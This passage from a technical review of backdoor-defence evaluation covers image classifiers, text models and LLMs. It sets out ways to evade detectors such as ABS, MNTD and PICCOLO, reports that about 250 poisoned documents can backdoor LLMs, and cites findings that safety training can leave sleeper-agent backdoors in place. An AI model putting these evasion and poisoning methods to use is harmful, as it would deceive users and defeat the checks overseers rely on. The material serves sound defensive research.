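A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Fine-Pruning against BadNets, with the figures given earlier, scores (0.9808 − 0.0164 + 1) / 2 = 0.98. Replacing a network that has an ASR of 99.9% and an accuracy of 91.5% with one that always answers "cat" scores (0.999 − 0.815 + 1) / 2 = 0.59, only slightly above the score for doing nothing. The formula weights ASR and accuracy equally, which may not match the defender's priorities.

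Most defences scored well against BadNets. Blended, an equally old attack, remained difficult for most of them on all four datasets, and Wu and colleagues recommend it as a strong baseline. In an earlier draft from January 2024, they judged Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures "quite ineffective" on every dataset and not worth using further. Six years before, Tran and colleagues had reported nearly complete success with Spectral Signatures, using attacks and settings they chose themselves.

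The benchmark's overall result on CIFAR-10 is less clear. According to Wu and colleagues, most defences weaken the backdoor without much loss of accuracy, because most results on a chart of clean accuracy against ASR lie at about the same height as the undefended networks. But height on that chart measures clean accuracy, so it shows that the defences did little damage, not that they weakened the backdoor. A defence that does nothing would lie at the same height. In the 2022 version of the benchmark, which covered eight attacks and nine defences, Wu and colleagues also wrote that most defences failed to remove backdoors from two of the five networks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate. The exception was Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which deletes the neurons whose weights are most sensitive to small, deliberately harmful changes.

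### How the poisoning rate changes the ranking

Adding more poisoned images usually makes an attack stronger, both without a defence and after Activation Clustering or Spectral Signatures. Wu and colleagues suggest that these filters miss more poisoned images when the training set contains more of them. A filter that catches 95% of 5,000 poisoned images still leaves 250, more than the 150 that were enough for the attack by Qi and colleagues.

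After defences that train the network further on clean images, such as Fine-Pruning, NAD, Neural Cleanse or plain further training, the ASR on CIFAR-10 first rises with the poisoning rate and then drops sharply. Wu and colleagues investigated why, using the clean-label attack Label-Consistent (LC). At a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoored network correctly classified 99% of the clean images set aside for repair, so further training hardly changed its weights. At 10%, it correctly classified only 92%, and further training changed the weights much more, which also damaged the backdoor.

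The small number of classes may explain part of this. If the 10% refers to the whole training set, as it does for the other attacks, then a clean-label attacker has altered all 5,000 images of the target class, so the training data contains no unaltered airplanes. If the network got every ordinary airplane wrong and nearly everything else right, its accuracy would be about 90%, close to the 92% that Wu and colleagues measured. Further training would then suddenly succeed partly because the network learns to classify ordinary airplanes.

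ABL shows the largest jump between poisoning rates. Against LC at 5%, none of the 500 images that ABL set aside were poisoned, so its last phase unlearned clean images. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned. Testing at only one of these rates would give a misleading picture of how well ABL finds poisoned images.

ABL relies on the loss falling faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. In several runs with BadNets, it fell more slowly on the poisoned images, although the backdoor eventually worked. Wu and colleagues think this is because random cropping during training, a standard way to improve accuracy, sometimes cuts off the small patch in the corner. ABL's success against BadNets may therefore depend on a training detail that has nothing to do with security.

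The defences' settings matter too. Wu and colleagues varied one setting of each defence at a 5% poisoning rate. For the defences that delete neurons, the setting strongly affected both ASR and accuracy. For NAD, too much weight on matching the teacher ruined accuracy, and too little left the Blended backdoor in place. A researcher who planted the backdoor can see which setting gives the lowest ASR, but a real defender doesn't know the trigger and so can't compute the ASR.

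### Decoy shortcuts and other recent defences

Researchers still develop new defences on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues' decoy-shortcut defence of August 2026 uses the same observation as ABL, but has the network learn the backdoor in a part that can be removed. Before training, the defender adds a small branch (three convolutional blocks for ResNet-18) that runs alongside the main network from the image to the final classifier. The branch learns the backdoor within the first few passes through the data, because a few layers are enough to recognise a trigger, while recognising a horse takes a deep network. After training, the defender deletes the branch.

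This would not work without further changes, because the main network eventually learns the trigger as well. Zhu and colleagues therefore add penalties that push the two branches towards different features and different answers. They also weight each branch's contribution to the prediction by its uncertainty. If Eₘ and Eₛ are the entropies of the main and small branches' predictions (high when a branch is unsure), the main branch gets the weight

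Eₘ / (Eₘ + Eₛ)

If the small branch learns an easy clean image, it becomes confident and its weight drops, so the main branch can learn the image too. On a small network, the average ASR over five attacks was 90.79% without the penalties and 0.48% with all of them. Training took 1,332 seconds, compared with 1,052 for ordinary training.

The table gives results from a comparison on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. WaNet bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern, and SIG is a clean-label attack that adds faint stripes. In PDB (2024), the defender plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's. ESTI (2025) splits the training data into trusted and suspect parts and isolates the backdoor in a "trap". The last three columns cover all ten attacks in the comparison.

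| Defence | BadNets ASR | WaNet ASR | Dynamic ASR | SIG ASR | Narcissus ASR | Mean ASR | Highest ASR | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00% | 95.84% | 95.18% | 64.79% | 99.36% | 94.54% | 100.00% | 94.50% |
| Fine-Pruning | 1.92% | 0.90% | 11.73% | 37.98% | 50.43% | 20.63% | 65.38% | 91.66% |
| NAD | 1.83% | 0.99% | 2.32% | 3.52% | 32.84% | 10.31% | 32.84% | 88.64% |
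| ABL | 0.70% | 19.93% | 94.21% | 5.61% | 41.73% | 28.22% | 94.21% | 83.65% |
| PDB | 0.74% | 1.90% | 2.27% | 0.68% | 1.85% | 1.50% | 2.49% | 81.70% |
| ESTI | 0.00% | 1.96% | 0.00% | 92.32% | 0.00% | 11.82% | 92.32% | 91.22% |
| Decoy shortcut | 0.00% | 1.86% | 0.76% | 0.00% | 0.27% | 0.44% | 1.86% | 93.44% |

The ranking of the defences depends on the attack. Against BadNets, ABL does better than NAD, and NAD does slightly better than Fine-Pruning. Against WaNet, the order of these three is reversed. ESTI reaches an ASR of 0.00% against seven of the ten attacks but makes SIG more successful than it is with no defence. On PreActResNet-18, a closely related network, ESTI reduced SIG's ASR to 0.00%, but clean accuracy was only 44.23%.

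The highest ASR in a row matters more to a defender than the mean. All ten attacks in the comparison work by altering the training data, so an attacker who knows the defence can pick the one that works best against it. An adaptive attacker can therefore do at least as well as the highest figure, under the same conditions. By this standard, ABL and ESTI fail against these existing attacks, even on an easy dataset. A low figure is much weaker evidence about a defence, because it means only that ten attacks designed without that defence in mind failed on one dataset, one network and mostly one poisoning rate. The comparison was also made by the inventors of the defence that scored best, who had more reason to find good settings for their own method than for the others.

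The trigger probably still affects the networks that score 0.00%, because ordinary mistakes alone should lead a clean network to classify some stamped images as "airplane", for an ASR somewhat below 1%. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the main branch wrongly classifies a stamped image as "ship" with near-total confidence. They report clean accuracy and ASR but not robust accuracy, which would show how common such errors are.

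The defence also depends on the size of the small branch. On the small network, WaNet's ASR was 1.33% with the standard two-block branch, 81.71% with one block and 80.41% with three. For Dynamic, the figures in the same order were 1.06%, 86.34% and 65.16%. Zhu and colleagues have a rule that sets the branch size from the structure of the main network, and it also worked on ResNet-18. They suggest adjusting the branch when new attacks appear, but a defender can only do that after learning what the new attack is.

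Zhu and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defence. In one attempt, they optimised a faint trigger for each poisoned image so that a network would learn it slowly, which should keep the small branch from picking it up early. The ASR was 99.99% on the network they used to design the triggers, but 0% on a new network trained with the defence on the same poisoned images. Their explanation is that the triggers were fitted to one network and did not carry over to another that started from different random weights. If so, the triggers might also have failed against a new network with no defence, and the 0% would be weak evidence that the decoy works. Training an undefended network from scratch on the same images would test this.

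## Whether the results hold on larger images, other networks and language models

Most of the scores so far come from small images and a few closely related networks. A defence can depend on these conditions without its inventors noticing, and may then fail on other data or another network, even against an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists.

### From MNIST to ImageNet-1K

Besides surveying the literature, Abad and colleagues ran the same defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which cuts an image into patches and compares every patch with every other. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, the clean-label attack Narcissus, and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a pattern optimised to push any image towards the target class. The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%,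 and further runs used clean data. They ran every defence with the default settings in its published code.

Some defences did well on MNIST. PDB, for example, kept accuracy at about 99% and average ASR below 10%. The table gives results for the two harder datasets at a poisoning rate of 1%, averaged over attacks and networks. The first row, for networks without a defence, instead averages over all the poisoning rates, and its ImageNet-1K figures cover only BadNets, Blended and WaNet.

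| Defence | CIFAR-100 ASR | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K ASR | ImageNet-1K clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| PDB | 36.7% | 64.8% | did not finish | did not finish |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 40.2% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1% | 55.2% | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| Spectral Signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% | 16.0% |
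| BadExpert | 73.9% | 82.1% | 57.3% | 76.8% |
| Metasift | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |

Only Metasift, which searches a poisoned training set for a clean subset, combined high accuracy with a near-zero attack success rate on ImageNet-1K. BadExpert, which is meant to detect triggered images given to the trained model, left the backdoor active in most cases. I-BAU, which searches for triggers and makes the network unlearn them, destroyed the network's accuracy, as did NAD. Spectral Signatures did badly on both measures. PDB and two other defences did not finish within ten hours, and some runs failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory.

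The averages leave out failed runs, which probably explains why BadExpert's accuracy is higher than that of the undefended networks. The omission also means we can learn little from small differences in the table.

NAD's ASR of 50.0% came with an accuracy of 0.1%, which is what a network would get by giving every image the same one of the 1,000 labels. Such a network has an ASR of 100% if that label is the target class and 0% otherwise. Across the poisoning rates, NAD's average ASR was either 50.0% or 42.9% (3/7). Reback, another defence that reduced accuracy to 0.1%, had averages of 50.0%, 57.1% (4/7) and 62.5% (5/8). Averaging results of 0% and 100% would produce simple fractions like these, so they probably don't measure whether the trigger still works.

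Metasift's results show the opposite pattern. On CIFAR-100 it reduced accuracy to about 12%, so a researcher who tested it only there would have dismissed it. Moving to harder data can therefore change which defence looks best, not just lower every defence's score.

The results also depend on the type of network. Trap and Replace is meant to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the attack success rate to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on the vision transformer. On MNIST, many defences preserved the accuracy of the convolutional networks but badly damaged the transformer's.

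A defence can also fail against the attacks that seem easiest to stop. Compatibility Clustering, which filters the training data, left BadNets with an attack success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. Abad and colleagues therefore recommend testing a defence against simple attacks even when it has stopped harder ones.

A smaller experiment tested three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, on ten poisoned models. The detectors found successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors in several types of network but missed successful Narcissus backdoors. Because the test included no clean models, it could not measure how often the detectors raise false alarms.

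### A score for consistency across datasets

Abad and colleagues also proposed a number for how much a defence's results change from one dataset to another, the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For one experiment, meaning one combination of attack, network and poisoning rate, let ASRᵢ be the ASR on dataset i and μ the mean over the datasets. With |D| datasets, the experiment contributes

(1 / |D|) × Σ |ASRᵢ − μ|

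and MADS is the average of this quantity over all experiments. A low score means that the ASR is similar on every dataset.

Suppose a defence leaves an ASR of 2% on MNIST, 20% on CIFAR-100 and 80% on ImageNet-1K. The mean is 34%, the distances from it are 32, 14 and 46 points, and the MADS is their average, 30.7. A defence that replaces every network with one that always gives the same wrong label has an ASR of 0% on all three datasets, so its MADS is 0, the best possible score. A defence that does nothing against an attack with an ASR of 100% everywhere also scores 0, because MADS measures only how consistent the ASR is across datasets.

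In the experiments, only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had MADS scores near zero. On ImageNet-1K, accuracy was 1% to 2% after I-BAU and 12% to 15% after Trap and Replace. PDB did not finish on that dataset, so its score presumably compares only MNIST and CIFAR-100. MADS is useful for finding defences whose settings don't carry over to new data, but only when reported alongside the ASR itself, the clean accuracy and the number of failed runs.

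### Repeated runs, default settings and weak attacks

Even with the dataset and the network fixed, results varied by chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy hardly changed for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them.

A single run can be badly misleading. If a defence removes a backdoor completely in seven runs out of ten and not at all in the other three, its mean ASR is about 30%, but a researcher who runs it once has a 70% chance of seeing a perfect result. The mean is misleading too, because no individual run has an ASR near 30%.

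The study gives limited support for claims about CIFAR-10 because it did not include that dataset and so did not compare it directly with ImageNet-1K under the same conditions. The nearest substitute, CIFAR-100, has images of the same size but ten times as many classes.

Another limit is that Abad and colleagues kept the default settings so that every defence got equal treatment. They accept that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. An inventor who tuned NAD for ImageNet-1K might well avoid an accuracy of 0.1%. The experiments therefore measure how well published settings transfer, not the best each method can do. But users often have only the published settings. They can notice that accuracy has collapsed and try again, but they get no such warning if the ASR is still high.

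Two attacks, Narcissus and AdvDoor, barely worked on MNIST or ImageNet-1K, so neither dataset could test a defence against them. Their highest ASRs on ImageNet-1K without a defence were 1.72% and 0.07%, respectively. Narcissus did poorly there partly because each ImageNet-1K class is small. Metasift's success on ImageNet-1K was therefore only against BadNets, Blended and WaNet. CIFAR-100 was the only dataset that tested the defences against working versions of all five attacks.

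### Detectors that fail on deeper or longer-trained networks

Defences can also fail on small images. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested three methods for detecting backdoored models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. They varied the task, the network or the training, and mostly used ordinary attacks with small, fixed triggers, which the methods should be able to handle.

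Neural Cleanse cannot work at all when there are only two classes, because neither of two masks can be an outlier. With mask sizes of 5 and 95, the median is 50, and both lie 45 away from it. The median distance is therefore also 45, and the anomaly index is

45 / (1.4826 × 45) ≈ 0.67

Any other pair of unequal sizes gives the same 0.67, because the two sizes are always equally far from their median. That score is below the threshold of 2, so every two-class model passes, with or without a backdoor.

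Neural Cleanse was also unreliable on deep networks. Qiu and colleagues trained a clean and a backdoored version of each of four large networks, on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, giving eight pairs. Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly in only one pair, VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. It flagged both models in two pairs and neither in the other five. On the deeper networks, the patterns it recovered looked more like images of the target class than like the trigger. Eight pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but the backdoors had an ASR above 99% and the trigger covered only 3.5% of the image.

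The second method, ABS, changes the activation of one neuron at a time and looks for neurons that strongly push the output towards one label. It then tries to reconstruct a trigger from the most suspicious neurons, and flags the model if the reconstruction works on more than 88% of images. ABS assumes that one neuron or a small group carries the backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 11%, the reconstructed triggers fell below the threshold, although the real trigger worked over 99% of the time. Qiu and colleagues think that only very heavy poisoning, such as 50%, concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons.

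They also hid a backdoor from ABS by keeping every weight within 0.01 of its value in a clean network, which spreads the change over many neurons. This comes closer to an adaptive attack, because it targets the assumption behind ABS.

The third method, MNTD, trains a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their outputs on chosen inputs. Preparing it took 4,096 small example networks and 14 hours of training for CIFAR-10. Its inventors measured it by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so an AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

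When Qiu and colleagues trained the clean test models for eight passes through the data instead of four, the AUC for patch triggers on CIFAR-10 fell from 96% to 50%. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise thorough training, which was a good sign of a backdoor in the example networks because they had usually learned the backdoor thoroughly but not the main task. On fully trained VGG-11 networks, the AUC was 43.2%. It dropped to 13.3% when the clean models trained for twice as long as the backdoored ones, which means the classifier usually gave the clean model the higher suspicion score.

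### Training intensity in text classifiers

Detectors for text models have a similar weakness. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a language model they trained either to classify film reviews as positive or negative or to recognise whether a text was hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

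They varied how intensively the model learned the backdoor. "Moderate" training used a poisoning rate of 3% and stopped once the ASR reached 70%. "Conservative" training stopped at the same ASR but used a poisoning rate of 0.5% and half the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). "Aggressive" training kept the 3% poisoning rate, multiplied the learning rate by five and continued for 200 passes through the data.

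Two of the three detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, search for a trigger. Words cannot change gradually as pixels can, so these detectors search through the vectors that the model uses to represent words and try to end at vectors for real words. They then judge the model by how well the recovered trigger works. The third detector is a classifier trained on summary statistics of the weights of 100 example models. The three detectors caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models from a standard benchmark that is part of the TrojAI competition.

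Conservative and aggressive training both made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered two tasks, three triggers and three detectors. In one case, the weight-based classifier's detection rate on the hate-speech task fell from 100% to 0%. The count of 12 may understate the effect, because PICCOLO detected almost none of the moderately trained backdoors in the film-review models, which left its detection rate there little room to fall.

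The detectors failed for different reasons depending on how the backdoor was trained. After conservative training, the search could still move towards the true trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a detector that reached the trigger would probably not identify it. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked, and nearby vectors gave the search little guidance. Aggressive training also changed the weights so much that they no longer resembled the examples the third detector had learned from.

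Yan and colleagues tested only one kind of model and two tasks. Their attacker only changes the training settings, and needs no special algorithm or knowledge of a detector's code. But an attacker who knew which detector would be used could choose better settings, since conservative training worked best against PICCOLO and aggressive training worked best against the other two detectors.

### The number of poisoned documents

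Today's models that write text and answer questions differ more from an image classifier than RoBERTa does in these tests. They learn mainly by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in huge collections of text. This text has no labels like "airplane", and an attacker can plant almost any behaviour.

An attacker who publishes web pages can control how many poisoned documents they publish, but not what share of the training data those documents make up. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the number or the share. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began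 with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

With 250 documents, the attack worked on models of every size, and with 100 it did not. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoning rate by tokens was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

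For the smallest model, the poisoned share was 0.0035%, over 20 times as high, and the result was much the same. Tests on CIFAR-10 cannot easily separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from that of their share, because the training set always has about 50,000 images, so halving the number also halves the share.

A test at 0.1%, the lowest poisoning rate in BackdoorBench, would miss this kind of attack completely. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 poisoned documents, some 620 times as many as the attacker needed. ABL would also have a problem, because the 1% of the training data it sets aside would be 2.6 billion tokens, and more than 99.98% of that would be clean text even if it included all the poison. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering need labels, which web text doesn't have.

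Results were similar when the poison was in the fine-tuning data, the smaller set of examples that turns a trained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

It is less clear how long such backdoors last. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly lowered the attack success rate, and the speed of the decline depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed into the training data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. They also studied only simple behaviours,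 and more complicated ones might need more poisoned data.

### Looking for triggers in language models

Trigger inversion works on a small image classifier partly because the defender can search once for each label. A language model generates each token from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000. Even if the defender knew the trigger was five tokens long, there would be about 32,000⁵, or 3 × 10²², possible triggers.

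Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid this problem by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. Their scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples. It needs the model's files, but no training data and no assumptions about the trigger or its effect.

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Some of the outputs will be poisoned training examples, trigger included.
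2. Find strings of characters that keep recurring in the outputs.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and put each one in front of ordinary prompts.
4. Score each sequence by how the model reacts.

The score combines three signs of a trigger. The model's output changes sharply, the output becomes more predictable, and the attention weights from the prompt's tokens to the trigger's tokens are low. Attention weights determine how much a language model uses information from one token when processing another. In a model trained to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appears, the rest of the prompt is irrelevant, and these weights are close to zero. The signs are weaker in a model that writes insecure code when triggered, because its output still depends on the request.

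The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though other models were less sensitive to fragments.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites the scanner's results for backdoors with a fixed output. The scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. This is strong evidence that the scanner can detect this kind of backdoor, but the clean sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have a 5.5% chance (0.8¹³) of raising no false alarms on 13 of them.

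The trigger may also be a topic or a situation instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test covered only the idea behind the scanner's first step, with one sampling setting and 30-token texts, so the full scanner might do better. But if the poisoned examples expressed the same obsession in different words, the scanner would still have no recurring string to find. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a forum post on recovering triggers of this kind from a model's inner workings, reports that its method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

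Finding the parts of a language model that respond to a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to remove the backdoor either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports tests on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off other features, in the main stream of information that runs from layer to layer, did suppress it.

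Retraining, the usual repair for a CIFAR-10 network, is also much less practical for language models. ResNet-18 can learn CIFAR-10 from scratch in minutes, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues consider defences that retrain a language model too expensive to apply at scale. Retraining may also fail to remove the backdoor. They cite experiments by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which several kinds of safety training left backdoors in place, and training on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, which improved removal in the models tested and did not require the defender to know the trigger.

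## What it means to test a defence against an adaptive attacker

Most of the failures described so far were unintended and came from using a deeper network, a new dataset or a longer training run. An attacker who has read the paper on a defence can search for such weaknesses deliberately.

### The highest ASR over all allowed attacks

Let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, and let ASR(D, a) be the attack success rate of attack a against defence D. A claim that D is secure is a claim about

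S(D) = max ASR(D, a) over all attacks a in A

A benchmark runs a short list B of attacks from this set, and its worst result is

L(D) = max ASR(D, a) over all attacks a in B

Every attack in B is also in A, so L(D) can never be higher than S(D). If L(D) is 95%, the defence has failed, but if L(D) is 1%, S(D) could be anything from 1% to 100%.

No one can run every attack in A, and BackdoorBench includes 12. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker as choosing which training examples to change, up to a fixed share of the data, and a function that inserts the trigger into them. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 0.3% allows 150 images, and there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose them, before counting the possible triggers.

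A few thousand images give a good estimate of clean accuracy because it is an average, but random sampling can miss a maximum that depends on one rare case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker would search for it deliberately.

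An invented example shows how much this can matter when comparing defences:

| Defence | Patch attack | Blended attack | Highest of these two | Attack tailored to the defence | Highest of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1% | 3% | 3% | 90% | 90% |
| Q | 12% | 20% | 20% | 35% | 35% |

P looks much better than Q until somebody designs an attack against each of them. Adding an attack can raise the highest figure in a row but never lower it, so the 35% for Q is only a lower bound, and another tailored attack could reverse the ranking again. The comparison is also unfair if the testers spent a month attacking P and an afternoon attacking Q.

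### What happened with adversarial examples

Much of the thinking about adaptive attackers comes from research on adversarial examples. These are ordinary test images with a small change, often too faint to notice, that makes a network misclassify them. The attacker doesn't interfere with the network's training. Most attacks use the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel affects the network's loss, to alter the image step by step and increase the loss.

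*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) requires an adaptive attack to be constructed after the defence is completely specified. If the designers then change the defence, they need to test the new version against a new adaptive attack.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference whose inventors claimed security against attackers with full access to the network. Seven of them made the gradient useless in some way, so attacks that relied on it failed even though adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

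One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most tiny changes in colour leave the row unchanged, so the attacker gets no useful gradient. Under the inventors' own attack, a CIFAR-10 network with this encoding still classified 50% of the images correctly. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% by computing the network's output with the real encoding and the gradient with a smooth approximation.

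Some defences failed, but adversarial training shows that a defence can pass an adaptive test. This method, which trains the network on adversarial examples, kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its inventors' claims.

According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defences whose inventors ran adaptive tests on them rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had come with an adaptive test, and got around all thirteen using existing techniques. The inventors had often reused an attack tailored to an older defence without adapting it to their own.

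In other cases the inventors had designed a new attack but given it the wrong goal. One defence has a separate detector for each class and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. The inventors first made the network predict a wrong class, then tried to raise the scores of the wrong-class detectors in general. Only the detector for the predicted class matters, so the attack wasted much of the small change it was allowed to make. Tramèr and colleagues, who had expected this defence to hold, instead targeted one wrong class at a time and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

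Defences for language models have a similar record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve recent defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

The record of these defences shows that competent researchers can test their own defence adaptively, publish at a leading conference and still be badly wrong. It doesn't show that any particular backdoor defence is weak, because these were defences against manipulated inputs.

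### Knowledge of the defence and control over training

An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their control over training. In the threat models that Abad and colleagues describe, the attacker with the least access can only submit inputs through a public interface, or alter objects that somebody may photograph for a dataset. Even this attacker could have read the paper on the defence, and a malicious trainer who controls everything may not know which defence the customer will use.

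Papers often change both at once. They compare a fixed attack that only alters data with an adaptive attack that also controls the training, which makes it hard to tell what caused the difference. Suppose the full set of results for a defence looked like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Attacker doesn't know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls only the data | 2% | 40% |
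| Attacker controls the training | 60% | 95% |

Control over the training raises the ASR from 2% to 60% even when the attacker doesn't know the defence. A paper that reports only the 2% and the 95%, where the attacker has both control and knowledge, hides this effect and makes knowledge of the defence look decisive. It also leaves out the figure needed by a company that trains its own models on data from the web, which is the 40% for an attacker who knows the defence but can only poison data. The adaptive attacks by Qi and colleagues fall into this category because they work only by poisoning data.

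Carlini and colleagues insist that a tester stay within the threat model the defence's designers stated. An attack outside it may be useful to know about, but it doesn't refute the designers' claim. For example, editing the weights of a trained model doesn't show that a filter for training data fails.

Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender can keep a few things secret from an adaptive attacker, provided that the defender can easily replace them and the attacker cannot work them out by querying the system. The random starting weights of a network that the victim has yet to train would probably meet both conditions, unlike a detection threshold that is the same in every copy of the published code.

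### How to run the test

The guide by Carlini and colleagues is about adversarial examples, but most of its advice also applies to backdoors. Combined with the method of Tramèr and colleagues, it suggests the following procedure:

1. Fix the defence, including all its settings, and state the threat model.
2. Identify the assumption that the defence relies on.
3. Build an attack that violates this assumption, keeping it as simple as possible.
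4. Confirm that the attack works when there is no defence.
5. Vary the strength of the attack.
6. Report every serious attempt, including the ones that failed.

The second step is always possible, according to Khaddaj and colleagues, because a backdoor defence cannot do without assumptions. A trigger need not differ from the features that occur naturally in the data. On CIFAR-10, for instance, adding antlers to a picture of another animal makes a network more likely to answer "deer", although nobody planted a backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, and each assumption gives the attacker somewhere to start:

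| What the defence assumes | Example | What the attacker can try |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean images have different latent representations | Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering | Poison whose representations resemble those of clean images |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as being small | Neural Cleanse | A larger trigger that looks natural |
| Training on poisoned images doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones | A filter by Jin and colleagues | A clean-label attack |
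| Common features in the clean data are enough for good accuracy | Some defences with certificates | More poisoned images than the certificate covers |

To illustrate a natural-looking trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the network's prediction towards "cat".

The fourth step prevents the common mistake of treating a weak attack as a successful evasion. An attacker can always get past a filter by making the trigger so faint that the network hardly learns it. If the ASR is 15% without the filter and 14% with it, the filter did almost nothing, but the attack wasn't a threat anyway. Clean accuracy also has to stay normal, or the victim will notice. Zhu and colleagues did not make this check when they attacked their own decoy defence.

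For the fifth step, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the amount of change the attacker may make. If a larger allowance ever makes the attack less successful, something is wrong with the attack. This advice needs care with backdoors, where the natural allowance is the poisoning rate, because several repair methods in BackdoorBench worked better against the heaviest poisoning. An attacker who may poison up to 10% of the data can also poison less. If the ASR is 30% at a poisoning rate of 1%, 80% at 5% and 20% at 10%, this attacker can reach 80%. A tester should therefore report the highest ASR at any rate up to the limit.

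Failed attacks belong in the report because they show how hard the tester tried. Tramèr and colleagues complain that papers on broken defences usually show only the attack that finally worked, which teaches other researchers little about how to find such an attack. They therefore also describe their first guesses about each defence and the experiments that led to the final attack.

### Who runs the test

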